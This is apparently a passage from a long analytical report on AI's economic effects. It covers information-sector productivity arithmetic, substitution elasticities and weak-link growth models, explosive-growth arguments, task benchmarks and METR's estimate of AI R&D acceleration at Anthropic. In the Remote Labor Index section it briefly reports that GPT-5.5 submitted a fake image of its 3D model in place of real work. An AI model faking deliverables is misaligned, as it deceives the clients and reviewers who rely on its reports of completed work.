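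McCrory also worked on the scenarios for 2030, which start from gains per case about a quarter as large as those from the conversations. Korinek and colleagues took their figures from field trials and leading firms instead. Even their extreme scenario assumes that by 2030 the gain will reach only half of the 1.6 that Claude estimated for 2025.

### The US information sector in 2025–2026

The forecasts above start from tasks, but the same arithmetic applies to a sector in the national accounts. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, real output per worker in the US information sector grew by 13.70%, compared with 2.17% in the economy as a whole, according to the FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). The post suggests that the sector's growth may be an early sign of gains from AI. The sector includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications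 and data processing, and employs 1.8% of workers.

The sector was growing fast long before generative AI. From 2010 to 2026, its output per worker rose an average of 7.68% a year, against 1.22% for the whole economy. Growth in the latest year was 6.02 points above the sector's average, and only this excess could be new.

Multiplying the excess by the sector's share of employment gives:

6.02 × 1.8% = 0.11 percentage points

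But workers in this sector produce far more than the average worker. In a country where 98 workers produce $100,000 each and two produce $300,000 each, making those two 10% more productive would raise total output by $60,000, or 0.58%. Multiplying the 10% gain by the two workers' 5.8% share of value added gives this figure, while multiplying it by their 2% share of employment gives only 0.2%.

The employment weight is correct for a different question, which is how much the productivity of the average worker rose when every worker counts equally. It would suit a claim about how many people's work AI has changed. For a claim about national output per worker, the value-added share is the one to use. Taking a share of 5.5%, close to what the information sector has had in recent years, the result is three times as large:

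6.02 × 5.5% = 0.33 percentage points

The sector's share of output has to be measured at current prices. The FRED Blog's data imply that in early 2024 the sector's real output per worker was about $585,000, against $143,000 for the whole economy. Multiplying that ratio by 1.8% gives a share of more than 7%, which is too high because real output is valued at the prices of an earlier year, when the sector's output was more expensive relative to other things.

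The choice of baseline makes as much difference as the weight:

| Growth to explain | Points | Employment weight | Value-added weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of the sector's growth | 13.70 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Growth above the national rate | 11.53 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Growth above the sector's own average | 6.02 | 0.11 | 0.33 |

The same two quarters of data can support a figure anywhere from 0.11 to 0.75 points. The bottom row is the most sensible for judging what has changed, but its baseline, the average since 2010, has two problems. It includes the latest year, without which the average would be about 7.3% and the excess 6.4 points. It also includes 2023 to 2025, when AI may already have been raising the sector's productivity. A baseline ending in 2022 would avoid both problems, but a single year can still be far from any average for reasons unrelated to AI.

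Even if the excess is calculated correctly, not all of it comes from workers using AI. New data centres need very few employees, so renting out their computing power raises the sector's output per worker even if nobody there works any differently. This gain comes from demand for AI and heavy investment, and a TFP figure would largely exclude it. The deflators for software and data services may also be wrong by several points in either direction. The sector also leaves out much of the work people mean when they talk about AI and programming, such as software that banks and hospitals write for themselves.

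Falling employment can also raise output per worker. Suppose the sector's output had grown by 8% while its workforce shrank by 5%. Output per worker would have risen by 13.7%, the same as in the data, but the sector would have added only 0.44 points to GDP growth (8% × 5.5%) instead of 0.75. The remaining effect on GDP would depend on whether the workers who left found other jobs and how much they produced there. Anyone using the 13.70% therefore needs separate figures for the growth in output and the change in employment.

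As a rough check, the starting values of Korinek and colleagues imply that by mid-2026 AI had added a total of 0.25 to 0.38% to TFP across all occupations. If the 0.33 points came entirely from people working faster with AI, a sector with 1.8% of workers would have contributed about that much in a single year. Either those starting values are too low, or a good part of the excess comes from data centres, prices and ordinary fluctuation. The second explanation seems more likely, because the 0.33 points include the effect of extra capital, which TFP excludes.

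With a weight of 5.5%, the information sector contributed about 0.75 of the 2.17 points of national productivity growth in the latest year, and about 0.42 of the 1.22 points in an average year since 2010, or about a third in both cases. Productivity growth nearly doubled in both the sector and the whole economy. About two-thirds of the national acceleration took place outside the sector, where growth in output per worker rose from somewhat under 1% to about 1.5%. Part of that increase may not be real, because the national series takes its employment figures from a survey of households while the sector's come from employers' payrolls, and one year of data can't establish the cause.

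## Allowing for how the rest of the economy responds

A sector's weight changes when its gain is large. When AI makes a product ten times cheaper to produce, buyers change the share of their money they spend on it, and the people and equipment that the sector no longer needs can do other work. The national gain can then be much smaller or much larger than a fixed weight implies.

### A sector that becomes ten times as productive

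Suppose a sector that receives 5% of all spending becomes able to make ten times as much with the same workers and equipment, and competition cuts the price of its output to a tenth. Productivity elsewhere stays the same, and anyone who leaves the sector is just as productive in another job.

The country's gain depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. When a product becomes 1% cheaper relative to everything else, people buy about σ% more of it relative to everything else. If σ is 0.5, they buy a little more but spend less on it. If σ is 1, its share of spending stays the same, and if σ is 2, its share rises.

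The standard constant-elasticity price index, which Korinek and colleagues also use, gives the new cost P of what used to cost 1:

P = [0.95 + 0.05 × 0.1^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ))

With σ = 0.5, the steps are:

1. The square root of 0.1 is 0.316, so the bracket is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.316 = 0.966.
2. The outer exponent is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, so P = 0.966² = 0.933.
3. The same total income now buys 1/0.933 = 1.072 times as much, a gain of 7.2%.
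4. The sector's share of spending is its part of the bracket, 0.0158/0.966 = 1.6%.

When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes 10^0.05.

| Elasticity | Gain in total output | Gain with unlimited productivity | Sector's share of spending afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 7.2% | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 12.2% | no limit | 5% |
| 2 | 45% | no limit | 34.5% |

The fixed-weight formula, calculated in logarithms, gives 12.2%, which is right only if the elasticity is 1. Multiplying the 5% weight by the 900% increase in productivity gives 45%, which is the correct answer for an elasticity of 2. This multiplication therefore assumes that buyers will move about a third of their spending to the improved sector.

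With an elasticity of 0.5, further progress in the sector soon adds little to total output. A second tenfold improvement would raise output by only another 2.3%, because the sector's share of spending would already be so small. The sector's measured productivity would still rise as much as before. Real growth is an average of the growth in each good, weighted by shares of spending. The economist Philip Trammell therefore argues that with self-replicating, general-purpose robots, either prosperity or GDP could grow explosively without the other.

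### Baumol's cost disease and large shocks

In 1967 the economist William Baumol explained why sectors with slow productivity growth take up more and more of an economy. If programmers produce ten times as much an hour and hairdressers produce the same as before, salons still have to pay enough to keep their staff from leaving for better-paid work, so haircuts become more expensive relative to software. People keep buying haircuts anyway, so sectors like hairdressing take a growing share of spending and increasingly determine how fast the whole economy grows.

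Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, estimate that such effects reduced US TFP growth by a total of 20 percentage points between 1948 and 2014, or about 0.3 points a year.

They also explain why sales are a poor guide to the effects of large shocks. Walmart and electricity production each had sales of about 4% of US GDP, so the fixed-weight formula implies that losing half of either would do the same damage. But shoppers can go to another store, while most businesses can't operate without electricity. In the worked example with an elasticity of 0.5, total output would fall by 18.6% if the 5% sector became ten times less productive, compared with a gain of 7.2% if it became ten times more productive.

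A better approximation multiplies the log change in productivity by the average of the sector's weights before and after the change. When Baqaee and Farhi allowed for the change in weight, the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output rose from 0.23% to 0.61%. In the worked example, the average weight is 3.3%, which gives a gain of 7.9%, fairly close to the exact 7.2%. For AI, the later weight is unknown, so anyone forecasting with this rule has to say whether they expect spending on the improved sector to rise or fall.

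### Weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply the same reasoning to tasks. In their model, every task is essential, and the scarcest ones, the "weak links", limit how much the rest can add to output. They put software at about 2% of GDP, using a narrower definition than the one behind the 4% used earlier. If AI did all of that work with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by only about 2%, assuming an elasticity of 0.5. If AI did half of all paid labour (a third of GDP) with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by about 18%, assuming their preferred elasticity of 0.3.

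These numbers are so low partly because the calculation holds the output of all other work fixed, which in effect assumes that the displaced office workers do nothing afterwards. If they and their equipment could move to the remaining work and be equally productive there, the 18% would become about 78%. This is probably too optimistic for the first few years, since an accountant can't immediately become a nurse, but over decades people do change occupations.

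The evidence for a low elasticity is reasonable but indirect. Most studies of how readily firms substitute equipment for workers find values of roughly 0.3 to 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still. They also cite the share of US business income paid for the use of computers and other information technology, which rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%. An elasticity below 1 predicts such a fall when computing power grows enormously, as it did. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, but note that estimates based on occupations range from below 1 to above 1.

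Growth can still be fast when elasticities are low, but it has to come from automating more kinds of work. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, and had only used better machines for the tasks already automated, at least 87% of the TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened. This estimate depends on ChatGPT's estimates of how many tasks firms had automated in each year. If the true rate of automation was half as high, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1.

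Their forecasts show how much the pace of automation matters. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. But if machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite by about 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people. (Nobody should take the infinity literally, but it shows that the same weak-links model can produce an explosion.)

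### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas accept that a textbook growth model can produce an explosion. When machines can replace workers, a shortage of workers no longer limits growth, and each additional machine doesn't have to add less than the one before. They doubt that double-digit growth will come soon because five assumptions would all have to hold:

1. Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
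2. People go on spending heavily on what AI automates, instead of moving their spending to things that still need human work or scarce physical inputs. Examples include messy jobs that are hard to specify and "relational" goods, which people want from another person.
3. Someone buys the additional output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
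5. Technology itself improves explosively because AI automates research.

They have also bet that growth in US real GDP per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. The bet is a weaker claim than their main forecast, since they would win it if growth reached 12%, even though the forecast would be wrong.

The second assumption restates the worked example, because if spending moves away from whatever AI makes cheap, the fastest-growing activities carry less weight in the economy-wide total. The fourth is easy to overlook, but when tasks depend on each other, damage to one can do great harm. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) warns that weak links may therefore speed up AI's risks even as they slow its benefits.

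The fifth assumption may not be necessary. Two of the models that predict explosive growth contain no general improvement in technology at all.

### The case for explosive growth

The best argument for explosive growth is that AI could become a kind of worker that people can build. Investment can double a country's machines but not its population, so there are eventually too few people to run additional machines. If AI systems can do the work that people do, investment produces both machines and workers.

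Epoch AI's model, described in *GATE* (2025), connects investment in chips and algorithms to automation and growth. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that world economic growth in the model can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires automating about 50 to 70% of tasks. The model includes bottlenecks, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.6.

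How can growth be so fast if the other 70% of tasks hold it back? The formula from the worked example gives part of the answer. Suppose AI did 30% of the economy's work, measured by spending, at no cost:

| Elasticity | Gain in output if the freed people and equipment stay idle | Gain if they move to other work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 17% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 104% |
| 0.6 | 71% | 144% |

A gain of 144% over five years is growth of almost 20% a year, even before counting growth from additional investment. Over thirty years, it is only 3% a year, and the 17% gain in the top row would be about half a percent a year. Weak links limit the total gain, but that limit rises steeply with the share of work AI can do, and annual growth depends on how quickly the economy reaches it. Epoch's elasticity is higher than Jones and Tonetti's, but both are below 1, so much of the disagreement is about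 how broad and how fast automation will be.

To try to slow growth in their model, Potlogea and Ho added investors who are uncertain how much AI can automate, developers who capture only part of the benefit of their research, and people who never move to other tasks. With all three, the model's world economy still grew 12% a year, about as fast as the East Asian economies at their peak, when AI had automated 40% of tasks.

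However, the model's short-run predictions are clearly wrong, as Potlogea and Ho acknowledge. They consider its default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. The model also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of its output, and they can't fully explain why actual investment was so much lower. Two of the three additions reduce the figure to about 15%, which is still far too high. It seems more likely that the model leaves out important costs and delays than that investors are missing an extraordinary opportunity, since the model doesn't explicitly include the time firms need to adopt a technology or the robots needed for manual work.

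Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, set out the theory behind such results. Suppose 1% more machines and AI workers raises output by β%, and 1% more research effort eventually raises the level of technology by about 0.32%. Growth keeps accelerating if:

β + 0.32 > 1

When the sum is above 1, doubling investment eventually more than doubles output, which pays for more investment and research. Workers now earn about 60% of national income, so β is roughly 0.4, the sum is 0.72 and growth doesn't accelerate. If AI could do all human work, β could approach 1. The sum passes 1 once β exceeds 0.68, so land, energy and other scarce inputs could hold back output somewhat without preventing explosive growth.

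Their second argument doesn't depend on technology improving. If the computing equipment and electricity for an AI worker as productive as an average American cost $15,000, and the country invested 20% of its income, output could grow by 30% a year. The $15,000 figure is based on a rough estimate of how much computation a human brain does, and on the assumption that AI software can use computing power as efficiently as a brain.

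After considering nine counterarguments, Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century. Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100, so their forecast is compatible with this one. Physical production could still limit growth. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, growth after labour is automated would depend on how fast factories, mines and power plants can produce more of themselves.

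AI can also improve the weak links directly. Software is an input to almost every industry, and a cheaper or better input can change how the buyer works. In the worked example, suppose the improved product also makes the other 95% of the economy 10% more productive. With an elasticity of 0.5, the total gain rises from 7.2% to 17.7%, so the 10% improvement elsewhere adds more than the product's tenfold improvement. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) criticises Jones and Tonetti's model on this point, because the model lets better machines replace people on a task but not make those people better at it. The essay also predicts that researchers will concentrate on whatever is holding production back, because removing a bottleneck brings such large gains.

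These are good objections to treating today's bottlenecks as permanent. But they need evidence from the industries that use AI, because we can't tell from the improvement in software alone how much hospitals or builders will gain from it.

### How much faster research adds by 2030

AI could raise growth further by speeding up discovery. Korinek and colleagues include this effect in their scenarios for 2030 but find it adds very little by then.

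In the model, research receives a set share of GDP, so if AI makes GDP 5% higher, the research budget is also 5% higher. That raises the rate at which technology improves by at most 5%, so TFP growth might increase from 1.00% a year to 1.05%. In the extreme scenario, research effort in 2030 is about 32% higher than it would have been without AI. If it stayed that much higher, the stock of ideas would eventually be only about 10% larger, because new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Most of that increase would take decades, and by 2030 the stock is only 0.6% larger.

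They say this result is likely a lower bound because the model leaves out some important feedback. In the model, new ideas make people more productive at everything they do, but they don't improve AI or automate more work. The scenarios assume how fast AI improves, so any gains from AI systems improving their successors are already "hard-coded". The model therefore can't produce the explosions that Erdil and Besiroglu describe, even though both rely on nearly the same estimate of how much additional research raises technology.

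The estimate may also be low because, in the model, AI helps research only as much as it helps the economy as a whole. Research involves far more cognitive work than the average industry, so AI could raise productivity much more in research than elsewhere. It is less clear how much that would add by 2030, because a drug discovered faster still has to go through clinical trials and a better battery still needs a factory to make it.

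### Private gains that cancel out

Using fixed weights also means counting a gain to one firm or worker as a gain to the country, which is wrong when people use AI to compete for something in fixed supply.

Suppose two shoe companies each sell $100 million of shoes a year. Either could spend $1 million on AI-written advertising and take $10 million of sales from the other. If both do it, neither sells more shoes, and they have spent $2 million between them. Yet each can truthfully say in a survey that it would lose $10 million in sales if it gave up AI. Adding up these answers would wrongly show a benefit of $20 million.

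Random assignment doesn't solve this problem. An experiment might give an AI tool for writing applications to half of 200 people who are applying for 20 identical jobs. If 15 of the 100 people with the tool get a job and only 5 of the others do, the tool appears to have raised the chance of success by 10 percentage points. But there are still only 20 jobs, so if everyone had the tool, the success rate would be 10%, the same as if nobody had it, and employers would probably have many more applications to read.

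Some of this activity does create value. Advertising can tell people about a product they prefer, and better applications can help employers find the right person. But the total benefit is much smaller than the sum of the private benefits, and can be negative. The same applies to lawyers on opposite sides of a case, or traders racing to react to the same news.

The rapid growth of firms that use AI can also mislead. Baqaee and Farhi note that products from different sectors mostly complement each other, while firms within a sector mostly compete. A software company that becomes much more productive may grow very fast by taking customers from its rivals, even as the sector's share of the economy shrinks because its product has become cheap.

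An inventor's profit can also understate the country's gain from a useful invention if competitors copy it or customers receive most of its benefit through lower prices.

### Measurements that would decide between the positions

Spending shares are the most direct evidence on the elasticity. If the price of AI-made software halves relative to other goods and its share of spending falls from 4% to 3%, the elasticity is about 0.57. If its share rises instead, the elasticity appears to be above 1. Estimating it this way requires a price index that adjusts for quality and data that cover a long period. Computers' share of income rose in the late 1990s because firms were still finding new uses for them, so an estimate from those years alone would have put the elasticity above 1. Today's rapid growth in spending on AI could make the elasticity look too high in the same way.

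Researchers can also measure how much AI speeds up a whole process. If programmers finish code five times as fast but customers get new products only 20% sooner, something else, perhaps testing or approval, is now the bottleneck. Repeating the measurement every year would show whether firms are removing bottlenecks or just reaching the next one. Moll and Imas's forecast would look much less likely to be right if AI began to shorten complete processes in construction, health care and government as well as in software.

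The full cost of having AI do a year of one person's work, including computing, supervision and correcting mistakes, would help test the claim that AI provides workers that people can build. A cost near $15,000 across most occupations would be strong evidence for Erdil and Besiroglu's argument, but a low cost in programming alone would not, because β would stay well below 0.68. Investment data would also help, since their argument requires a large and sustained share of national income to go into AI workers and the machines they use.

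Comparing the resources spent on research with the improvements that reach users, such as approved medicines, crop yields or the cost of storing a unit of electricity, gives better evidence of progress than a rising number of papers or experiments. If each research dollar soon produced several times as much usable progress, and some of that progress automated more work, Korinek and colleagues' small research effect would clearly be too low.

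When one person's gain may come at another's expense, experiments should compare whole markets instead of individuals. Giving an AI application tool to every job seeker in some cities and to none in others would show whether more people find work or find it sooner, and whether they stay longer in the jobs they get.

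## Judging whether software is an early signal or an exception

Automating all software work would by itself add only about 2% to GDP, so AI's effect on the economy depends on whether other kinds of work are automated too. Many people who build AI products are confident that this will happen soon.

### The argument that software is just early

*Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer 2026) makes the best-known case that software is an early signal. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI startup, writes that he describes an app in plain English, leaves his computer for four hours and returns to a finished product, which the AI has already tested by opening it and clicking through it. He thinks people in law, finance, medicine, accounting and customer service are about to have the same experience, within one to five years according to the people building the systems. His reason is that AI substitutes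 for cognitive work in general and is improving at all of it at once. A factory worker who lost a job to a machine could retrain for office work, but someone who retrains now will find AI improving at the new job too.

Shumer adds in the longer original, *Something Big Is Happening* (2026), that AI companies focused on coding first. If so, software changed early because of a business decision, and other work will change when the companies turn to it.

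Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, makes a more careful case in *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025). He sees no reason for AI's effects to stay in one field, because developers train the best programming models on very general data and these models are often good at many other things. Models do worse in ordinary work than in tests, because real assignments are vaguer and success is harder to measure. Barak calls this a "messiness tax" and suspects that it only delays progress.

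Suppose AI can complete programming tests that would take a person eight hours, but only one-hour tasks in messy work. If the length of task it can complete doubles every six months, as Barak assumes, AI will manage eight-hour tasks in messy work after three doublings, or a year and a half. Barak is less sure about physical work, where nobody knows whether the same trend holds.

Programmers' experience can't settle whether software is an early signal or an exception, because they would have noticed the effects first whether AI is going to change all office work or mostly suits programming. Shumer's evidence from outside software includes a managing partner at a large law firm who uses AI for hours every day and compares it to a team of associates. Another lawyer, a friend of Shumer's, keeps finding reasons why it won't work at his firm. Shumer thinks the friend is missing what is coming,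 but the friend may know of real obstacles to using AI in law firms.

### What is unusual about software

A computer can test most programs quickly and cheaply, but nobody has an equivalent test for a legal strategy. AI companies train models by rewarding attempts that pass these software tests, and a trained model can use the tests to correct its own code before anyone sees it.

Software has other advantages too. Nearly everything a programmer works with is already digital. Models have learned from an enormous amount of public code, much of it with a record of bugs and their fixes. Most software needs no licence or official approval, so a programmer can often put AI's work into use the same day. Programmers can also build missing tools themselves, while a nurse who wants to connect AI to patient records has to wait for the hospital.

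Some of these advantages are probably temporary. Companies can pay experts to produce training data, and hospitals can connect their records. Shumer concedes that regulation, legal responsibility and the need for physical presence will slow AI down, but thinks the delay will be temporary. The difficulty of checking an answer seems more lasting, because it often comes from the work itself.

In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey bases a reply to Shumer on this difficulty. He points out that a spreadsheet doesn't invent arithmetic and a search engine doesn't fabricate sources, whereas AI can be wrong in ways that look plausible. Where somebody is accountable for the result, a person with the relevant expertise still has to check it, which Frey calls the "verification tax". In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to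 answer for a court filing with fabricated citations that its own review had missed and opposing counsel had found.

The size of the tax depends on how long checking takes. Suppose a job takes a person ten hours. AI produces a draft almost immediately, somebody checks it, and if it is wrong the person does the whole job by hand. The average job then takes this many hours:

| Time to check a draft | Half are wrong | One in ten is wrong | None is wrong |
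| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half an hour | 5.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Four hours | 9 | 5 | 4 |

When one draft in ten is wrong, the same model makes one worker nearly seven times as productive and the other only twice as productive. In the bottom row, even a perfect model would make the worker only 2.5 times as productive as long as people kept checking its drafts. People may eventually stop checking, though. Programmers hardly ever inspect the machine instructions that a compiler produces from their code, because those instructions are so rarely wrong.

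Frey's evidence doesn't fit the argument neatly. Frey attributes the gains of customer-support agents partly to standardised tasks whose results are easy to evaluate. But the example of a heavy verification burden, METR's 2025 experiment in which AI slowed developers down, comes from software. Ease of checking therefore varies a lot within a sector. A new app that Shumer can try out in five minutes is much easier to check than a change to a million lines of code that other people depend on.

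### How broad the improvement is

The largest test of AI on ordinary work comes from the research group MIT FutureTech. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) gave tasks from the O*NET catalogue to 41 AI models. People with experience in the job then rated each answer as a manager might. The preliminary results in March covered over 3,000 tasks and 17,000 evaluations, and the July version covers 6,648 tasks and more than 60,000 evaluations.

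Across all models, 60% of answers were usable without edits, 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. Computing was not where AI did best:

| Job family | Usable without edits | Average time for a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 64.9% | 3.8 hours |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |
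| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |

This supports Barak's point that the models are general. But the tasks are only those where GPT-4 judged that AI could save at least 10% of the time, so the 69% for repair workers doesn't measure how well AI repairs a boiler. The prompt also contained all the information needed, which somebody in a real office has to find. The models couldn't open files, use other software or ask questions, and had to answer in at most 700 words. That limit seems too low for the computing tasks, which take people 20 hours on average. Mertens and colleagues reply that 84% of answers were under 600 words, but the models may have kept their answers short because of the instructions.

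The results also suggest that progress follows a different pattern outside software, with success falling less steeply as tasks get longer. METR's tests are mostly of software, and the slope in METR's data implies that a model that succeeds at 60% of tasks of one length would succeed at about 34% of tasks ten times as long. In the MIT data, the figure is about 53%.

Because the slope is so flat, a small rise in the success rate greatly increases the length of task that AI can do at any given rate. Mertens and colleagues find that this length doubled every 2.7 months, which is faster than Barak assumes, but that the failure rate takes 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve. Barak considered a scenario in which the share of work left to people halves each time the manageable task length doubles, which would take an occupation from half automated to 97% automated in two years. Barak called this extremely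 aggressive, and the MIT data suggest that it is far too fast for most office work. If the recent trend continues, Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88 to 97% by 2030, which they regard as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. The newest models they tested date from 2025.

The Remote Labor Index is closer to real employment and more current. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 projects that freelancers completed on Upwork. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news article, the projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and web apps, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

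The best agent succeeded at 2.5% of projects in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. That is a rise from 6 to about 99 of 240 projects in just over a year.

This is the best evidence for the view that software is an early signal, because many of these fields have little to do with programming. The projects share some of software's advantages, since they start with a written brief and digital files and produce files that need no official approval. But no automatic test can measure whether a client will like an animation, so AI can evidently improve quickly without such tests.

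Part of the rise came from changes in how the agents worked. By July, a second AI agent was acting as a demanding client, opening the files and sending faulty work back. The spending limit for Claude Fable 5 was $150 a project, compared with $50 for the others. Human reviewers are still necessary because AI reviewers overstated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake image of its 3D model, and a reviewer could detect the fake only by opening the model itself.

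The index excludes finding out what a client wants and any work that requires a team, a licence or a physical presence. Epoch AI tried to include more of the surrounding work by testing models on its own staff's tasks, such as planning research projects, where the models have to gather the context themselves. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the leading models earned 65% of the available marks on average. A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two strongest, met Epoch's standard for employees.

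### Inference from AI laboratories

Some forecasters generalise from the companies that build AI, an even narrower base than software. Their main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff studied internal data for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

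The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI's help with the research accounts for about 80% of it. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

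The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its predictions within days. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly moved. Their preferred method extrapolated how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading AI companies. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the three, then gave even odds that AI able to replace a company's best human researchers would exist before 2029.

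In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected such AI in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their largest single reason was METR's report, from which they calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's model had given that result less than a 4% chance.

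Several of the methods point to 2027, but they are not independent. One extrapolates the recent pace of progress and another uses Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research it has automated, so an error in one company's data could affect both. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, but this also starts from METR's report. If progress has actually sped up by a factor of 1.4 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has sped up progress by a factor of only about 1.3.

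Still, one laboratory can be enough for a claim about AI progress. If Anthropic automates its research, the best models will improve faster even if no other company manages the same, so it doesn't matter much whether Anthropic is typical. It matters a great deal for a claim about GDP. AI laboratories have all of software's advantages in an extreme form, since their staff build the AI they use and there are standard tests for much of what they produce. METR's assessment is therefore poor evidence of how much AI will speed up hospitals and builders, though it is better evidence that they will soon have much more capable AI.

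### From faster AI progress to GDP

How much this should change a growth forecast depends on what the forecaster thinks highly capable AI would do to the economy. The experts surveyed by Karger and colleagues disagree mainly about that question.

Those experts expected growth of about 4% a year if AI progress is rapid, against an overall median of 2.5%. Suppose growth would be 2% without rapid progress. An expert who gives rapid progress a 25% chance then expects 2.5% on average. If METR's report persuades this expert to raise the chance to 75%, the forecast rises by only one point, to 3.5%. Another expert who keeps the chance at 25% but thinks rapid progress would mean growth of 20% expects 6.5%.

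*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) says GDP forecasts differ largely because AI researchers expect human-level AI and most economists do not. That may be true of published forecasts, since low ones like Acemoglu's assume AI roughly as capable as it was when they were made. When Karger and colleagues asked people about the same future AI, much of the disagreement remained. However, their rapid scenario has AI overtaking people at many tasks by 2030. If AI can do all white-collar work by the end of 2027, the experts' 4% forecast may no longer be a good guide.

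Apart from bottlenecks, even very capable AI might change little because firms combine people with different strengths, while copies of the same AI model all have the same weaknesses. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models this and finds that a team of people can outcompete an AI that is more capable than any of them. But its model also predicts a sudden shift towards one giant AI firm once AI becomes good enough at coordination, so slow change at first would not rule out rapid change later. The newsletter post *AI anxiety*, a reply to Shumer, gives simpler reasons for caution. Factories took decades to reorganise around electricity, and richer societies have usually taken some of their gains as leisure, which GDP does not count.

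### Scoring the next sector

A forecaster can treat software as a source of hypotheses about which features matter. The procedure has three parts.

1. List the features that produced the gain. Comparisons within software help here. If AI speeds up new projects much more than old ones in the same company, light regulation can't be the reason, but ease of checking might be.
2. Score the next sector on each feature, before looking at reports of how well AI is doing there. It is best to score particular tasks, because a sector usually contains both easy and hard ones.
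3. Write down a prediction with a date, a measure and a probability.

The following scores, from 0 to 2, are rough judgements that people in these occupations could improve:

| Feature | Software | Bookkeeping | Litigation | House-building |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quick, cheap checking | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Digital inputs | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Plentiful training data | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Little regulation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
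| Users who can build their own tools | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Adding up the columns would weight all five features equally, which is probably wrong. The Remote Labor Index suggests that a low score for checking slows AI down less than one might expect, while a builder's lack of digital inputs could stop it almost completely until robots improve.

Shumer's forecast that everyone else is "about to" have the programmers' experience is hard to test because he names no measure. A forecaster who believes the scores might instead predict that by the end of 2028 the median US bookkeeping firm will serve at least 50% more clients per employee than in 2026, without making more errors (60% likely), and that house-builders will cut labour hours per house by at most 5% (90% likely). If builders cut their hours by 30%, Shumer's forecast is closer to the truth than the table's scores. If even the bookkeepers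 gain almost nothing, software is more of an exception than its five advantages suggest.

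## Moving from job losses in exposed occupations to the whole labour market

Most evidence that AI is reducing employment comes from occupations with high exposure, meaning that AI could do or speed up much of the work. The best-known study finds a large and growing employment gap between young workers in more and less exposed occupations, but no widespread loss of jobs.

### Evidence from four countries

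*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from ADP, which runs the payrolls of US firms with over 26 million employees. It followed a fixed set of these firms and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, using GPT-4's ratings of what a language model could do. It measured how employment had changed since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

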